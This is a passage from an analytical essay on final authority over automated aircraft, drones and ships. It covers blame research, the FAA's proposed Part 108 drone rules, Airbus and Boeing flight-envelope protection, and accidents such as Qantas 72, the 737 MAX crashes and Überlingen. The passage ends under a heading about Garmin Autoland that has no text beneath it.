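But her argument is narrower than its reputation suggests. She distinguished failures that develop within seconds, which only an automatic response can handle, from those that leave several minutes to think. She proposed remedies, including regular periods of manual control and simulator practice, and concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. A commander may therefore be unable to take over because too little was spent on training.

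### Three claims that need separating

"The captain is only there to take the blame" usually bundles together three claims:

- The commander seldom acts.
- The commander could not act effectively.
- Institutions keep the office because someone must answer for accidents.

How often the commander acts depends on what counts as acting. Airline pilots spend little of a flight with their hands on the controls, but on many ordinary days they make decisions about fuel, weather and diversions.

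Even where the power really is rarely used, as one would expect of a reserve power, that does not show whether it works. An American captain might go years without using the emergency clause in section 91.3. If smoke then fills the cabin and the captain descends at once, whether that saves the aircraft depends on how much time there is, what the crew know and whether the controls respond, not on the number of earlier emergencies.

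A reserve power can also influence decisions without anyone using it. An airline dispatcher who knows that the captain may refuse a route has a reason to plan one the captain will accept, and this effect would not appear in a record of refusals.

Bainbridge's work does show one way that rarely using the authority can leave a pilot unable to use it. Pilots who seldom fly a descent by hand lose the skill, even though they keep the legal right to descend. An airline can prevent this by having them practice in training.

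The claim about why institutions keep the office is separate because it concerns their motives. Bainbridge offers some support for it, since she expected humans to remain in dangerous systems partly because the public "will not accept" such systems without them. But an office can reassure the public or provide someone to blame and still carry real power.

Each claim predicts something different:

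| Claim | Design | Accident findings | Court outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander seldom acts | Override controls work, but crews rarely touch them | Few accidents turn on a commander's decision | No particular pattern |
| The commander could not act effectively | Handovers leave too little time, information or control | Competent crews also fail when they face the same events in a simulator | Courts that follow actual control excuse the commander and look to the maker or the company |
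| Institutions keep the office because someone must answer | Companies cut the commander's tools or training but keep the post | Reports stop at the commander despite evidence of design or management faults | Courts punish commanders who could not have prevented the accident |

After the *Tampa* affair, governments widened the legal protection for a master's decisions. This is some evidence against the claim about motives, because they had little reason to protect the decisions of someone whose only job was to take the blame.

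### Do investigators stop at the commander?

James Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, concluded that front-line operators are rarely the main instigators of disasters in complex systems. If he was right, a fair investigation should often lead to managers, designers and regulators.

American investigators often name organisations as causes of accidents. Holloway and Johnson's *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents* covers 114 major reports that the National Transportation Safety Board adopted between 1996 and 2004. The two researchers separately classified every cause the Board had named. Across all types of transport, organisations accounted for about half the causes and individuals for about a third.

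Of the 16 marine reports, 14 or 15 cited a company or regulator, depending on the analyst, and 9 or 10 cited an individual. The split was much closer in aviation, where organisations accounted for 44% or 47% of the causes and individuals for 42% or 43%. Nine of the 30 aviation reports cited individuals but no organisation.

This is good evidence that investigators do not routinely stop at the captain, though it is weaker for aircraft than for ships. The count left out the Board's shorter reports, classed maintenance errors under individuals, and did not separate accidents that involved automation. It also did not cover the press, where Elish found most of the blaming. The industry itself may also be slower than its investigators to look beyond the crew. In *What's Behind Human Error?*, the marine engineer Martin Shaw writes that people in shipping who discuss human error almost always mean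 the seafarer's.

### How people divide blame in experiments

Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) tested the idea more directly with cars in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. They asked people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. In each crash, one driver steered while a second watched and could step in, and each could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human.

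The second result is close to what Elish would predict. It applies to a commander who fails to correct a faulty autopilot, because both have made errors. The first result is evidence against a general tendency to blame the human.

Matija Franklin and colleagues (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed a fully automated car more than a human driver. The two studies suggest that people readily blame a machine acting alone, but shift some of that blame to a human supervisor when there is one. But the participants were members of the public judging short stories about cars. Judges and accident investigators have far more evidence and time, and may divide the blame differently.

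### Does blame make commanders careful?

Defenders of the doctrine can accept that the title assigns blame and argue that this is useful. A captain who will have to answer for the flight has a reason to check the fuel and question the computer. Defenders can also argue that someone has to be accountable when something goes wrong. An article on AIhub warns that calling a failure "autonomous behavior" can seem to explain it while hiding the people who designed and authorised the system.

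The evidence that accountability makes pilots careful is mixed. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested airline pilots in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no clear difference. But pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Pilots may develop that feeling over years of command, or careful people may already have it.

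A captain who fears blame may also leave an autopilot they doubt connected, because an error made by following the machine is easier to defend. At a forum recorded in the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), a speaker named Ito called it "a huge risk to override a machine and then be wrong."

Fear of punishment also keeps people from reporting problems. Perrow's book describes a reporting scheme that American aviation regulators started in the late 1960s. They presented it as non-punitive, but pilots and controllers did not support it. In 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misread a confusing chart and the controllers' messages. United Airlines had already warned its own pilots of the hazard through an internal reporting scheme, but TWA had no such scheme. The regulators then started a new one, run by NASA, that promised immunity except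 in extreme cases. It drew more than 4,000 reports a year.

Accountability can only improve decisions that a commander is able to make. If the warning comes too late or the controls do not respond, fear of blame will not help a captain do any better.

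## The case for giving the authority to the operating company

If a commander often lacks the time or the controls to prevent an accident, a regulator can give the final authority to someone else. The obvious candidate is the operating company, which chooses the equipment, writes the procedures and hires the staff. The United States has proposed a version of this for drones.

In August 2025 the FAA published a draft of Part 108, rules for drones that fly beyond the sight of the people running them. FAA (2025) presents the draft as a "predictable and clear pathway" to routine package delivery, farm work, surveying and similar uses. Flights would stay at or below 400 feet. Drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) with their load, but none of the listed uses involves carrying passengers.

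### From one pilot per flight to one supervisor per company

The existing rules for small drones, in eCFR's *Part 107* (2016), follow the airliner model. Every flight has a remote pilot-in-command, who holds an FAA certificate and has final authority. According to RotaryXC's training page *Remote PIC Responsibilities*, the pilot may let an uncertified person fly, but must supervise them directly and be able to take control immediately. The pilot may also hand command to another certified pilot during the flight.

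Part 108 would have no pilot-in-command. The company would hold an FAA permit or, for riskier work, a certificate, and would appoint an operations supervisor. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* quotes the FAA as describing the supervisor as "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" safety and security across every drone the company flies. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary to keep conditions safe.

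| | Part 107 (in force) | Part 108 (as proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Final authority | Remote pilot-in-command, for one flight | Operations supervisor, for all the company's drones |
| Watching the flight | The same pilot, or someone under that pilot's direct supervision | Flight coordinator |
| Aircraft per person | One, unless the FAA waives the limit | Several, if the FAA approves |
| FAA pilot certificate | Required | Not required for either role |
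| Training | The pilot passes an FAA test | The company trains its staff, and coordinators need five hours on the make and model |
| Human control | The pilot must be able to direct the aircraft | The coordinator can intervene, but the drone largely flies itself |

Coordinators would have limited control. Pilot Institute says the drones would need "simplified user interaction", meaning that they keep themselves stable and fly the route with little human input. A coordinator would be more likely to tell a drone to land or return than to steer it. The manufacturer's manual would state how many drones one coordinator may watch, and the FAA would decide case by case on proposals to fly several at once.

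Some flights might not have a coordinator. The FAA lists both positions as required for companies with a certificate, but a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*, says companies would appoint coordinators only "as needed". Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that in some cases one supervisor could oversee a whole fleet of highly automated drones, and that some experts found the draft inconsistent on this point. Recreational flyers would not need a supervisor but could fly only one drone.

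The FAA's explanation, quoted by Pilot Institute, is that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease" as drones become more autonomous.

The draft gives final authority to a supervisor employed by the company, not to the company itself, in almost the same words that section 91.3 uses for an airline captain. But the captain is on board and has authority over one flight. The supervisor would have authority over as many as 100 delivery drones under a permit, and possibly more under a certificate, and would not necessarily be watching any of them.

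U.S. airlines already supervise flights from the ground without taking command of them. Section 121.537 of the federal regulations (reproduced on the website CustomsMobile), which covers charter and cargo airlines, makes the director of operations responsible for having each flight monitored for delays, mechanical trouble and dangerous conditions. The pilot-in-command still has "full control and authority in the operation of the aircraft". A regulator could therefore give drone companies more duties and still keep a pilot-in-command for each flight.

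### The final rule

The FAA had not published the final rule by 3 December 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). Congress had set a deadline of 7 December. An executive order had called for the rule sooner, by about March or April according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

The FAA sent its final text to the White House office that reviews federal regulations on 10 July. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted that the substance was not yet public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the supervisor and coordinator roles have changed. In January 2026, the agency reopened public comment through the notice *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. It asked for comments on right of way and on the devices aircraft use to broadcast their position, but not on command. This is weak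 evidence that the roles are unchanged, because the FAA already had more than a million comments from the first round and could have changed the roles in response to those.

### Why give a company the last word?

When a delivery drone loses its radio link, nobody can give it an order, so what it does next depends on its software and the procedure the company prepared. Under the draft, the company would need FAA approval for the area where it flies. It would have to mark the boundaries, estimate the number of daily flights, identify the take-off and landing sites, and plan for lost communications. It would also decide how many people to put on duty and for how long, up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week.

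By the time a drone takes off, the company has made most of the decisions that affect its safety. Making the company responsible for those decisions would answer Elish's complaint that the person nearest the machine takes the blame for choices other people made. Billings's argument would also lose its premise, because the pilot would no longer bear the responsibility.

However, the company does not make all the choices. The manufacturer sets the drone's operating limits, and a separate data service may keep drones apart from each other and from other aircraft. After a collision, the company could blame either. Supporters of company authority can answer that the company, unlike a flight coordinator, chose its suppliers.

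A regulator can also learn more from auditing a company than from examining one pilot. The draft would require a record of every flight, including its path and the staff assigned to it. Companies would report unplanned landings, losses of control, failures of the data service and any flight that caused more than $500 of damage to property. If one aircraft model kept losing its link in cold weather, the pattern would show up across hundreds of flights, even if each pilot had seen it only once. The company could then fix the whole fleet with one software update.

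Another reason is that a company can buy insurance and compensate victims on a scale that few employees could. An insurer can charge the company more if it has a poor record, and the FAA can fine it. Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* adds that the FAA could suspend or revoke a company's privileges if its staff failed to meet safety standards, which would threaten the whole business.

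The argument from auditing is weaker for companies that need only a permit. The FAA's summary mentions a safety management system only for companies with a certificate. A permit holder could apparently run 100 delivery drones of up to 55 pounds each without such a system.

Commercial UAV News also argues that when software is tracking thousands of moving objects, a pilot would "only delay the decision". This is probably right about swerving to avoid a collision, and Bainbridge made the same exception for very fast failures. But someone must decide whether to fly in poor weather or ground the fleet after two unexplained crashes. People have minutes or days to make these decisions, so the speed of the software is irrelevant to who should make them.

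Supporters also point to existing drone flights beyond visual range. The economist Diana Furchtgott-Roth notes in a Heritage Foundation comment that the FAA has issued thousands of exemptions and that these flights have not led to a "rash of accidents". But the flights have generally kept a pilot-in-command, so their record is good evidence that drones can fly safely out of sight, and much weaker evidence that they can do so without a pilot in charge.

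### Objections from pilots and from a drone company

The FAA argued that certifying remote pilots was unnecessary because nobody on board a drone controls it. The Transportation Trades Department (TTD), a federation of 39 American transport unions that includes ALPA, objects in *FAA Must Prioritize Safety* (2025) that many of a pilot's traditional duties remain with the person on the ground. TTD wants remote pilots to have training and certification equivalent to those of commercial pilots on crewed aircraft.

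TTD also considers five hours of supervised experience too little. It says other commercial operations require at least 25 hours with a check pilot on flights that earn revenue. Under the draft, a coordinator could complete all five hours in training without taking part in a real delivery.

The unions that oppose removing the remote pilot have jobs at stake, but DroneUp, a drone delivery company, also "unequivocally opposes" the change and calls the term "flight coordinator" ambiguous. Its objection is harder to dismiss as job protection, since a delivery company would normally welcome cheaper staffing. DroneUp might still benefit from a rule that made its competitors hire certified pilots too.

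Much of the wider opposition had little to do with command. Pilot Institute reports that pilots' groups objected strongly to giving drones right of way over some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position.

#### Who decides in an emergency?

Suppose a coordinator is watching ten drones when an ambulance helicopter descends towards a road accident beneath them. If the helicopter is broadcasting its position, the drones should move out of its way automatically. If the software fails, someone has to decide whether to land all ten where they are, perhaps on the road, or send them home across the helicopter's path. The supervisor has final authority, even though the coordinator is watching the drones.

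The draft lets the coordinator intervene without waiting for permission. But if the supervisor called and said to keep flying, the coordinator would apparently have to obey. At sea, by contrast, nobody ashore may restrict a master's decision about the safety of life.

The company would have to record who was assigned to each flight, so critics go too far if they say that investigators could not identify the person on duty. Investigators would have more trouble establishing whether that person had the time and the power to act.

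Outsiders might also struggle to reach the right person during the emergency. TTD points out that air traffic controllers speak directly to the pilots of crewed aircraft but would have to deal with these drones through "a layered system of digital services". Ryan reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

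#### What does the decider stand to lose?

An airline captain who makes a fatal mistake may die with the passengers. A remote pilot is safe on the ground but can still lose the certificate needed to work. Under Part 108, a coordinator would face neither risk. The company could dismiss a careless coordinator, but it might also be pressing for the flight.

The company could lose its permit, which might matter more to it than any one pilot's certificate. But regulators rarely want to close a large business over one bad decision, and a fine may cost less than a day without deliveries. A company can weigh that fine against the profit from flying in marginal weather, while a captain on board has a strong personal reason not to.

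A supervisor who is "directly responsible" for a hundred drones has less chance of preventing a particular crash than a captain has on one aircraft. If the FAA or a court took those words literally, a manager who was not watching would take the blame and replace the pilot in Elish's moral crumple zone. A rule that made the company itself responsible, whoever was on duty, would avoid this better than the FAA's draft does.

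### Pilots on the ground and aircraft without pilots

ICAO has kept the commander in its new standards for international drone flights. The operating company designates a remote pilot-in-command, who commands the flight and is answerable for its safe conduct. On a long flight, control may pass from one station to another, so the crews have to make clear at each moment who is flying. The standards do not cover aircraft that allow no pilot intervention, which ICAO puts in a separate category.

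The American and international approaches can coexist because they cover different kinds of flight. An international drone may share controlled airspace with airliners and have to follow instructions from controllers in several countries. A Part 108 drone would stay near the ground in one country, where national rules take precedence over ICAO's. An American company also could not take the Part 108 model across a border without permission, because Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, bars pilotless aircraft from flying over another State without that State's special authorisation.

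China has gone further than the American proposal by approving a pilotless aircraft for passengers. The EH216-S is a two-seat electric aircraft built by the Guangzhou company EHang. It follows a programmed route while staff at a ground centre monitor it, and the passengers have no flight controls. The Civil Aviation Administration of China certified the design in October 2023 and EHang's production in April 2024. In March 2025 it gave an EHang subsidiary and a joint venture in Hefei operating certificates to carry paying passengers, with sightseeing flights planned first.

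Those certificates approve a design, a production system and two operating companies. None of them alone determines whether someone in the ground centre is the aircraft's commander. They show that a regulator will accept a passenger aircraft on which nobody can take over from the computer. But a short sightseeing trip along a fixed route is among the simplest kinds of passenger flight. An airliner three hours from the nearest runway with a sick passenger and a fuel leak needs decisions that nobody can fully programme beforehand.

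### Why the master is harder to abolish

The FAA can remove the pilot-in-command from low-level domestic flights by changing its own regulations. A flag State cannot do the same for a ship's master, because article 94 of UNCLOS obliges it to put every ship in the charge of a qualified master. The article mentions qualifications in seamanship and navigation, which a company, as a legal entity, cannot hold.

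UNCLOS would also be hard to amend. Under its simplified procedure, a single State can defeat a proposal by objecting within twelve months. The alternative is an international conference, and any amendment would then bind only the States that ratified it. States have never amended the convention by either route. ICAO's rules are easier to change, since its Council can amend an annex by a two-thirds vote and a government that disagrees can give notice that its own rules will differ.

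A flag State might give the title of "master" to a company's shore supervisor. UNCLOS does not say where the master must be, so this might satisfy its text. But the supervisor would then take on the master's duties to rescue people and the master's protection from the company's interference, and would differ from a commander on board only in location. Similarly, the IMO's 2026 code gives companies new duties for remotely run ships but keeps a human master. A port State could also refuse to let the ship in if it thought the title was a sham.

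### Five questions that divide the three positions

The dispute over who should have the last word depends largely on facts about machines, companies and courts. The three positions part on five questions:

- Can the commander override the automatic system? If software can refuse the commander's order, the people who chose its limits already hold part of the final authority.
- Does the commander know enough to decide? An override is of little use to someone who cannot tell that the position on the screen is wrong. If better displays and training can fix this, the case for a human commander survives. If they cannot, the critics are right that the commander has a duty nobody could perform.
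- Is the commander free to decide against the company's wishes? If captains and masters really do refuse unsafe orders, giving their authority to the company would remove a check on it. If they seldom dare to, the company has the last word already, and the law might as well make it answer for that.
- Who answers after an accident? If courts and prosecutors look for whoever had actual control, the claim that the title mainly assigns blame loses force.
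- Can someone command from a distance? If a person ashore can judge the danger and act in time, a craft can have a human commander with nobody on board. If the link is too slow or unreliable, or one person has too many craft to watch, governments must choose between keeping a commander on board and relying on the company and its software.

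## Whether the pilot can override the aircraft

The law gives the pilot-in-command final authority, but it does not require manufacturers to build aircraft that carry out every command. This made little difference on older airliners, where cables ran from the control column towards the wings and tail, and a pilot who pulled hard enough could stall the aircraft or overload its wings. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the controls send electrical signals to computers, which work out how far to move the control surfaces. Airbus brought digital fly-by-wire into airline service with the A320 in 1988 and used it to set limits that the pilot cannot exceed. Boeing followed with the 777 in 1995 but let the pilot exceed the limits by applying enough force to the controls.

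### Airbus's hard limits

When its systems are working, an Airbus flies in "normal law". A control law is the set of formulas that converts the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) for the A350 give some of normal law's limits. However hard the pilot pulls or pushes, the nose will not rise more than 30 degrees above the horizon or drop more than 15 degrees below it, and the aircraft will not bank beyond 67 degrees. If the pilot releases the stick at more than 33 degrees of bank, the aircraft rolls back towards 33.

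The computers also limit the load factor, which is the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight and is 1 g in steady level flight. The FAA required Airbus to let pilots reach at least 2.5 g with the flaps retracted and 2 g with them extended. The bank limit is consistent with the 2.5 g figure, because the load factor in a level turn equals 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle and reaches 2.5 g at about 66 degrees. A much steeper level turn would exceed the load limit anyway.

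The computers also limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the airflow breaks away from the wing and the aircraft stalls. With the sidestick fully back, the computers hold the aircraft just short of the stalling angle, and they add thrust if the aircraft gets too slow. The angle-of-attack protection held the nose lower than Sullenberger commanded as he landed on the Hudson.

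John Lauber, who ran Airbus's safety office in Washington, explained the company's reasoning to Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*. Most fatal accidents happened when crews lost control or flew a working aircraft into the ground, so Airbus asked what fly-by-wire could do about both. An ordinary airline pilot may rarely exceed 1.25 g in a whole career and has little feel for flying close to a stall. A pilot who suddenly sees a hillside ahead in an Airbus can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will hold the best angle of attack, retract the speed brakes and apply take-off thrust. Lauber said pilots lose less height this way than by judging the pull themselves.

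Airbus (2023) reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. This is a manufacturer's figure, and newer airliners have improved in other ways too. Airbus also lists Boeing's 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among the aircraft with such protection, so the figure supports envelope protection in general but does not show that hard limits work better than soft ones.

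According to Airbus, the limits remain in place after any single system failure, but some or all of them may be lost after several failures. The aircraft then changes to "alternate law", which has fewer protections, or to "direct law", in which the control surfaces follow the stick directly. The Air France A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 was in alternate law because ice had blocked its speed sensors. The pilot flying held the nose up and the aircraft stalled, which normal law would have prevented. A crew may therefore gain more authority over the aircraft when the instruments are least reliable, and with little practice at using it.

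### Boeing's softer limits

*Boeing B-777*, a textbook chapter by Boeing engineer Gregg Bartley (2001), describes the alternative. When a pilot tries to roll a 777 past 35 degrees of bank, about half the Airbus limit, a motor pushes the control wheel back. The pilot feels this as a warning and can continue the roll by turning the wheel harder than the motor does. The column also becomes much harder to move if the pilot tries to fly too slowly or too fast.

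A switch on the 777's overhead panel cuts out the main flight computers and connects the pilot's controls electrically to the units that move the control surfaces. Some failures, such as the loss of all airspeed and altitude data, also make the computers change to a simpler mode without envelope protection.

Boeing (2000) stated the principle in almost the words of section 91.3: "pilots, not computers, should have final authority over an airplane". Its 777 chief pilot, Frank Santoni, added that the two pilots' controls move together, so each can see and feel what the other is doing. The release setting out this design philosophy was also a sales document. Boeing issued it at the Farnborough air show and used it to promise airlines savings of up to $315,000 per aircraft on pilot training.

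### Would more override have saved anyone?

Evans also interviewed Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked on aircraft design for ALPA. Engineers build airliners to withstand one and a half times the 2.5 g design load, or about 3.8 g. Rogers thought a pilot about to hit a mountain should be able to use that margin, since overstressing the wings does less harm than hitting the ground. He proposed a button on the sidestick that would allow 3 g with one press and 3.5 g with two.

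The best example on his side was a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that went out of control over the Pacific in 1985 after an engine problem. It fell from about 40,000 feet to 9,000 feet in roughly two minutes. The crew pulled about 5 g while recovering, which tore off large parts of the tail, and then landed in San Francisco. Lauber replied that an Airbus would not have entered the dive, because its computers would have descended to regain speed as the plane slowed. He also thought that an extra half g could take a pilot from the edge of a stall into a full one, and that nobody had the data to train pilots to use such a button.

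The physics supports Lauber's view at low speed. The maximum load factor a wing can produce before stalling, in g, is the square of the ratio of the aircraft's speed to its level-flight stall speed. On a landing approach at 1.3 times the stall speed, that is about 1.7 g, well short of the Airbus limit, so Rogers's button would do nothing. It could help only above about 1.6 times the stall speed, as in high-speed dives and some pull-ups to avoid mountains, which were the cases Rogers had in mind.

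American regulators have left the choice to manufacturers. The FAA acknowledged in 2014 that some pilots were used to having spare manoeuvring capacity for extreme emergencies, but it found no safety reason to reject Airbus's limits. Under the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2023) for the A321neo XLR, pilots may or may not be able to override such protections, depending on the design. The protections must not interfere with the manoeuvres needed in normal and emergency operations, but a manufacturer can ensure this only for emergencies its engineers have thought of, and the protections also depend on accurate sensors. ALPA, the only organisation to comment, supported the conditions.

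### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers. The captain, Kevin Sullivan, was the pilot flying, with the autopilot engaged. The aircraft had three units that measured its speed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack. One of them began sending false values in short spikes, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

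The autopilot disconnected, and Sullivan began flying by hand. The crew received a stream of fault messages, along with warnings that the aircraft was flying both too slowly and too fast. Two minutes after the first spikes, the nose dropped sharply.

The flight computers had a filter for bad data. They normally averaged the angle of attack from two of the units and compared it with the third. If one value jumped, they ignored it and used the last good figure for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike was present when those 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it as real. One false value of about 50 degrees got through this way, when the true angle was about 2 degrees. The computers responded as they would to an approaching stall and moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, to push the nose down.

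Sullivan pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond at first. In normal law, a pilot cannot use the stick to raise the nose past the angle-of-attack limit, and the computers were treating the aircraft as already beyond it. Their nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, according to FlightGlobal, and then the aircraft responded to the stick. By then the dive had thrown almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were hurt. A second, milder dive came nearly three minutes later, and again pulling back had no immediate effect. Sullivan landed at Learmonth, on Australia's north-west coast, about 50 minutes after the first dive.

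He could have stopped the faulty unit's data from reaching the flight computers by switching the unit off from the overhead panel. But the crew did not know that this unit was causing the dives, and no checklist included switching it off. Eight days later, Airbus issued a bulletin on what to do after such a fault (ATSB, 2011). It later redesigned the software so that one bad unit could not have the same effect.

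The investigators never found the cause of the spikes. They knew of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, according to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011). But for those two seconds, the captain had no authority over the aircraft's pitch. An override button on the stick would probably not have helped much, because the command ended before most people could have recognised the problem and pressed it.

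In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze during the climb from Bilbao, and the computers rejected the third, which was working. The nose dropped and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The pilots stopped the descent but had to keep holding the stick back until they switched off one of the air data units, which put the aircraft into alternate law. European regulators then told A320-family crews to switch off two of the three units if this happened. Airbus pilots can therefore override the automatic protection, but they have to recognise the fault and cut off the data it uses.

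### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 is an older design, and its pilots still move most of the controls through cables. For the MAX, Boeing fitted larger engines further forward on the wing. At high angles of attack, these produced extra lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, so the control column did not get harder to pull back in the way the rules required. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

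MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle-of-attack reading was too high, it moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. The pilot could stop and reverse the movement with thumb switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released them if the reading was still high. Boeing had set no limit on repetitions. After several, the stabiliser could push the nose down harder than the pilot could pull it up with the column.

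The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight and did not compare its reading with the other's. If the angle of attack really was high, it would fall as the nose came down, and MCAS would stop trimming. But if the sensor was faulty, its reading might stay high, and MCAS would then keep trimming the nose down.

Pilots did not know about MCAS because Boeing, with the FAA's agreement, had left it out of their manual. On earlier 737s, pilots could stop the automatic trim from pushing the nose down by pulling back on the column, but Boeing had disabled this cut-out while MCAS was operating. The alert meant to tell the crew that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft, because Boeing's software enabled it only on those with an optional display.

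On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high, which caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than twenty times with the thumb switches. He then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The night before, a different crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They turned off the electric trim with two cut-out switches and trimmed by hand with the trim wheel for the rest of the flight.

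After the crash, Boeing reminded airlines of the cut-out switches and told them that MCAS existed. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used those switches within minutes of take-off. But the engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the trim wheel too hard to turn. The flight data suggest that the pilots then switched the electric trim back on. MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 on board. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS had played a central part, but they thought the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to how the crew had managed the speed.

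Boeing assumed that a crew would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and respond correctly within about four seconds. According to a US congressional inquiry, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised the assumption because Boeing had not tested it with all the alarms that a failed sensor would set off at once.

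Boeing had promised pilots final authority, and its aircraft gave crews three ways to override the software, but they needed to know which to use, in what order and how soon. The earlier Lion Air crew's recovery shows that it was possible, but it would be unreasonable to hold crews to that standard when Boeing had not told them about the system.

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and shuts off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and its stabiliser movement is limited so that the pilot can still hold the nose up with the column alone. The disagreement alert works on every aircraft, and pilots must practise handling these failures in a simulator.

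### When the computer outranks the controller

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates whether any of them is on course to collide with its own. If one is, the systems on the two aircraft coordinate their resolution advisories, so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. This works only if neither crew does the opposite.

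On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev 154 and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was working two screens while his colleague rested, and part of his warning equipment was disabled for maintenance. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, they received an advisory to climb from their traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS). They briefly discussed the contradiction, the controller repeated his instruction, and they continued to descend. The DHL crew also descended, following their own TCAS advisory. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the advisories began, killing all 71 people on board, many of them schoolchildren.

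German investigators named the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending as the immediate causes. They also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided 17 months earlier after a similar conflict between a controller's instructions and those from TCAS.

In 2003, ICAO made explicit that a resolution advisory takes priority over a controller's instruction. A pilot who receives an advisory must follow it immediately and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once the crew report the advisory, the controller must stop directing the aircraft until the crew report being clear of the conflict.

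The pilot may depart from a TCAS advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft. Stall and terrain warnings, for instance, take priority. Seeing another aircraft is usually a poor reason to disregard TCAS, because the pilot may be looking at the wrong one, especially at night. The system's calculations are based on the pilot starting to respond within five seconds, or two and a half seconds if the advisory changes.

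This restriction on final authority comes from a rule rather than from software. It is justified because a commander who chooses independently may steer into the other aircraft's escape path. The pilot is still responsible for the manoeuvre under Annex 2.

Airbus has linked TCAS to the autopilot, an arrangement European regulators first approved on the A380 in 2009. If the autopilot is on when an advisory arrives, it flies the climb or descent, which avoids both a slow response and a startled pull on the stick. The pilots monitor the manoeuvre and can disconnect the autopilot to fly it by hand, but the rule against manoeuvring opposite to the advisory still applies.

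### Emergency automatic landing

Airliners have landed automatically in fog for decades with the crew supervising, but the American avionics company Garmin designed its Emergency Autoland for when nobody on board can fly. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the idea came from a 1999 accident in which a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure. Its pilots did not answer controllers for nearly four hours before it crashed, killing all six on board.

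Regulators first certified Garmin's Autoland in 2020, and more than 2,500 aircraft now have it (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). A passenger can start it by pressing a button. It can also start automatically if the pilot does nothing for a long time, if the aircraft flies erratically or if the cabin loses pressure. According to the British Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), the system then picks an airport within 200 nautical miles, announces the plan by radio, flies the approach, lands and brakes to a stop on the runway. A pilot can cancel it at any time by pressing the red autopilot disconnect button.

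The first recorded use of Autoland in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. At about 23,000 feet it suddenly lost cabin pressure, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. The aircraft began an automatic emergency descent, and then Autoland activated. Over the radio, a synthetic voice reported "pilot incapacitation", and the aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

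#### Could the pilots have flown it?

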